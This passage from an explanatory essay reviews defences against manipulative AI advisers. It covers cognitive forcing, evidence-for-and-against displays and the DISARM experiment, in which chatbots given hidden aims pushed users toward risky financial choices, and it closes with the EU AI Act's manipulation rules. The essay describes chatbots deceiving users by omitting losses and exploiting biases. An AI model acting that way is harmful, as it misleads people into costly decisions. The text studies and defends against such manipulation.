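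These participants accepted wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and its explanation straight away, though they still accepted some. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, so a company that judges its product by customer satisfaction has a reason to remove those designs. The protection was greater for people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. People with this trait were also the best at resisting persuasion in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Cognitive forcing may therefore give the least protection to the users who need it most.

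In a later study, *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional judgement first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so deciding first did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

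This fits the idea that a first decision gives people a position to defend. Cognitive forcing protects against simply accepting the AI's answer, but it may increase confirmation bias. The protection is also incomplete even when people answer first, as all of Jones and colleagues' students did before the chatbot responded, and as Danry and colleagues' participants did before they read false explanations of headlines.

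What the client decides in advance probably matters. Writing down "I'll buy the technology fund" gives her a choice to defend, whereas "I won't accept more than a one-in-ten chance of losing a third of my deposit" gives her a standard for any fund, set before the adviser described life in a new flat. Such a limit could counter goal over-valuation because it would stay the same even if she came to want the flat more. It works only if she then learns the real odds. None of these experiments tested such limits.

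### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI". The user chooses which options to consider, and the system gives evidence for and against each one without recommending any of them.

One way to calculate this evidence uses the weight of evidence. For a fact *e* and a hypothesis *h*, it is

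weight = log₂ [*p*(*e* | *h*) / *p*(*e* | not *h*)].

A fact that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true has a weight of +1, and one that is half as likely has a weight of −1. On this scale, the ten facts about the technology fund add up to zero, while the bank's three favourable ones add up to +3. Showing both columns makes it obvious how much the bank left out.

In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested showing people evidence for and against each hypothesis. These people made more accurate decisions than those who received a recommendation or only an explanation, and they relied on the AI less. However, they rejected good advice slightly more often than people who received a recommendation.

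Other results are less encouraging. Chenglei Si and colleagues had 80 online workers check claims with the help of a language model or a search engine. People relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. Giving them explanations both for and against the claim reduced this overreliance, but they did no better than with the search engine. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, people were not significantly more accurate with two conflicting explanations than with none. Readers who see a good argument on each side still have to work out which is stronger, and may choose the one they like.

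Showing users evidence on both sides could counter confirmation bias by presenting unwelcome facts, and goal over-valuation by making them see the risk. But someone still chooses the evidence, and a bank could list five strong reasons for buying a fund and five weak ones against it. That list would look balanced and mislead users more effectively than an open sales pitch.

Stating the risks in a fixed format leaves less room for this. In a 2009 trial by Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, people saw adverts for two heartburn drugs with either a short table of benefits and side effects or the usual small print. With the table, 68 per cent chose the better drug, compared with 31 per cent without it. A similar table for funds could give the chance of a large loss and its size in euros. The people in the drug trial were not also hearing from a chatbot, however, and prominent warnings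 have a drawback. In Efendic and colleagues' experiment, reading that a technology's risks were high also lowered people's opinion of its benefits.

### Flagging manipulative tactics

Software could also point out manipulation as it happens. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested such an interface with 488 people. Each person asked a chatbot for advice, and the chatbot had a hidden harmful aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

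About half the participants used DISARM, an interface that interrupted the conversation after the chatbot's third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it put a small tag under each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the tactic's name, how it might influence them and the hidden aim it might serve. A summary counted the tactics used so far.

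On a scale from 0 to 100, people without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. Those with the interface moved 3.3 points, or 78 per cent less. After adjusting for differences between topics, the gap was 12.1 points, with a confidence interval from 7.9 to 16.3.

This result is far better than those of general warnings. One reason may be that DISARM identified the hidden aim and the words that served it, whereas Greubel and colleagues' notice to investors did not identify which fund would earn the bank money. However, Smith and colleagues tested the interruption, tags, explanations and summary together, so a single sentence naming the hidden aim might have produced most of the benefit.

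DISARM also had information that it would not have in ordinary use. The researchers made the chatbot plan its tactic and aim before each reply, and the interface displayed that plan. When two researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with either of them. A company that wants to manipulate its customers won't disclose its chatbot's plan, and the experiment gives no evidence that a tool could work without it.

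False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose 20 of an honest company's 1,000 replies use a manipulative tactic, and a tool flags 18 of them along with a tenth of the other 980. Of its 116 flags, 98 would be wrong. Users might learn to ignore the flags or start to distrust good advice. The experiment can't show which, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. There is some sign that distrust can spread. After learning what the chatbot had been doing, people in both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than before. The belief that assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further among those who had used DISARM.

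Recognising manipulation did not always lead people to resist it. Participants with DISARM offered no resistance in 40.5 per cent of their messages. They challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6 per cent, and disputed its advice about six times as often. Their belief that the chatbot was ethical fell more than their intention to follow its advice. Smith and colleagues worry that a protective interface could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative system, and suggest that the interface should sometimes help them leave.

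### Carli and colleagues' design proposals

Carli and colleagues argue that developers should make a system as safe and dependable as possible before adding explanations that show users it is working properly. An explanation can help the client notice a bad recommendation, but she will get fewer bad recommendations if the bank ranks funds by their value to customers.

They then propose several rules for explanations, one of which is that an explanation should adapt to the conversation and not to a profile of the user. The adviser would answer the client's doubts as she raises them, without using stored data about her personality or preferences. This would prevent some abuses, but the studies in earlier sections suggest that profiles are not the main danger. Personalisation added little to persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, and Batista and Griffiths's chatbot needed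 only the guess that people had just typed. Carli and colleagues also want the system to build its arguments on the user's counterarguments, which is very close to what GPT-4 did to the consultants. Under a safer rule, the adviser would cover the topics the client asks about but choose its facts based on the full record.

Each recommendation should have its own explanation, tied to its purpose. If the adviser suggests the technology fund, monthly instalments and a smaller emergency reserve, one paragraph about beating house prices might sound convincing for all three. But it would leave out that, if the fund falls, the smaller reserve does nothing for her returns and leaves her short of cash. When a recommendation has several effects, the explanation should cover more than the most attractive one.

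The most important information should come first, because readers lose attention and patience as they read. Carli and colleagues count anything that affects safety, freedom of choice or money as most important. They suggest deciding the order by assessing which fundamental rights a recommendation could affect and which of those most need protection. Spillner and colleagues found that people often spent less than five seconds on an explanation, which supports putting risks at the top. This order also suits a client who is already planning her purchase, since a warning at the end would reach her when she is thinking about how to buy.

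Carli and colleagues prefer "paternity of choice" to autonomy as the aim. They regard the perfectly rational consumer as a myth, and ask that a person can recognise a decision as her own, for reasons that make sense to her, even emotional ones. The explanation should therefore show how a recommendation serves her stated goal, without urging her to act, and leave her free to disagree. This standard respects a client who knowingly takes a large risk for the sake of a home. But it is hard to test whether an explanation meets it, because people can feel that a decision is their own after someone has steered them into it.

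The paper reports no tests of these proposals. In the last one, Carli and colleagues want regulators to judge a technique rather than its effect, because it is hard to prove that manipulation changed someone's decision. A company that aims a technique at the vulnerabilities of a chosen person or group would be legally responsible even if the target saw through the attempt.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits

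Carli and colleagues, writing about a draft of the European Union's AI Act, argued that lawyers should assess persuasive explanations mainly under Article 5, which deals with manipulation, rather than Article 13, which deals with transparency. The draft Article 5 covered only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of certain vulnerabilities, and only physical or psychological harm. The final version also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and "significant harm" can be financial.

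Article 5(1)(a) sets several conditions, and a practice is prohibited only if it meets all of them. They apply to the bank's rationale as follows:

| Condition | A rationale that leaves out the fund's losses |
|---|---|
| The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Likely if the bank ordered the omission, less clear if training produced it |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Plausible, because the client doesn't know the main risk |
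| People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Hard to prove for one client |
| The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Plausible for a third of a deposit |

The European Commission published guidelines on these prohibitions in February 2025. They distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy. They recognise that an AI system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without its developer intending it. On that reading, the bank could not excuse itself just because no engineer decided to stop mentioning losses. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the courts can settle what "purposefully" requires.

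Greubel and colleagues' experiment shows why it is hard to prove that a chatbot changed a particular investor's decision. The chatbot that promoted the worse fund raised the share of investors who chose that fund from 36.3 to 65.6 per cent. If it put nobody off the fund, it changed the decisions of about 45 per cent of those who chose it (29.3 out of 65.6). A court could be confident that the chatbot had misled many investors and still think that any particular investor who chose the fund would probably have done so without the chatbot. Article 5 refers to groups as well as individuals, so such evidence could still be useful.

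In any case, the harm in that experiment would be too small for Article 5 to apply, because the worse fund cost a typical investor about 2 per cent of the final amount. Article 5 therefore doesn't cover a lot of profitable manipulation in which each customer loses a little.

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. It might apply if the bank aimed its rationale at people in severe poverty. Confirmation bias and a strong wish for a flat are not on the list, because nearly everyone has such weaknesses. The tendencies that Carli and colleagues identified therefore matter mainly under Article 5(1)(a), as weaknesses that a manipulative technique may exploit.

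The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and fines for breaking them have been possible since August of that year. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities do most of the enforcing, so users' protection depends largely on which cases those authorities choose and how much evidence of harm they demand.

Ordinary consumer law may apply better to the bank's rationale. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from leaving out important information if the omission is likely to make an average consumer buy something she would not otherwise have bought. It does not require significant harm or a manipulative technique, and it applies whether a person or an AI system wrote the text. Its weakness is that the average consumer is presumed to be reasonably well informed, observant and careful,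 so the bank could argue that she would have looked up the fund's past losses.

### Why a right to an explanation is not enough

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some important decisions that rest on high-risk AI systems. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the right would cover the man whose loan the bank refused. It would probably not cover the client, who received only a recommendation and made the decision herself.

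Even the loan applicant has a right only to clear and meaningful reasons from the bank. The bank still chooses which accurate reasons to give, and it can compare him with whichever group puts the factor most convenient for the bank first.

A right also helps only those who use it, and many of Chan's loan officers skipped the explanation, some apparently to protect a bonus. The Harvard Business School AI Institute concludes from his study that organisations must also arrange incentives and decisions so that people use the transparency available to them. For the client, this could mean being automatically shown the fund's losses before she can press "buy".

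The loan applicant would be better protected if he could also choose which group the bank compares him with. He could then ask for a comparison with each group and see how much the two lists of reasons differ.
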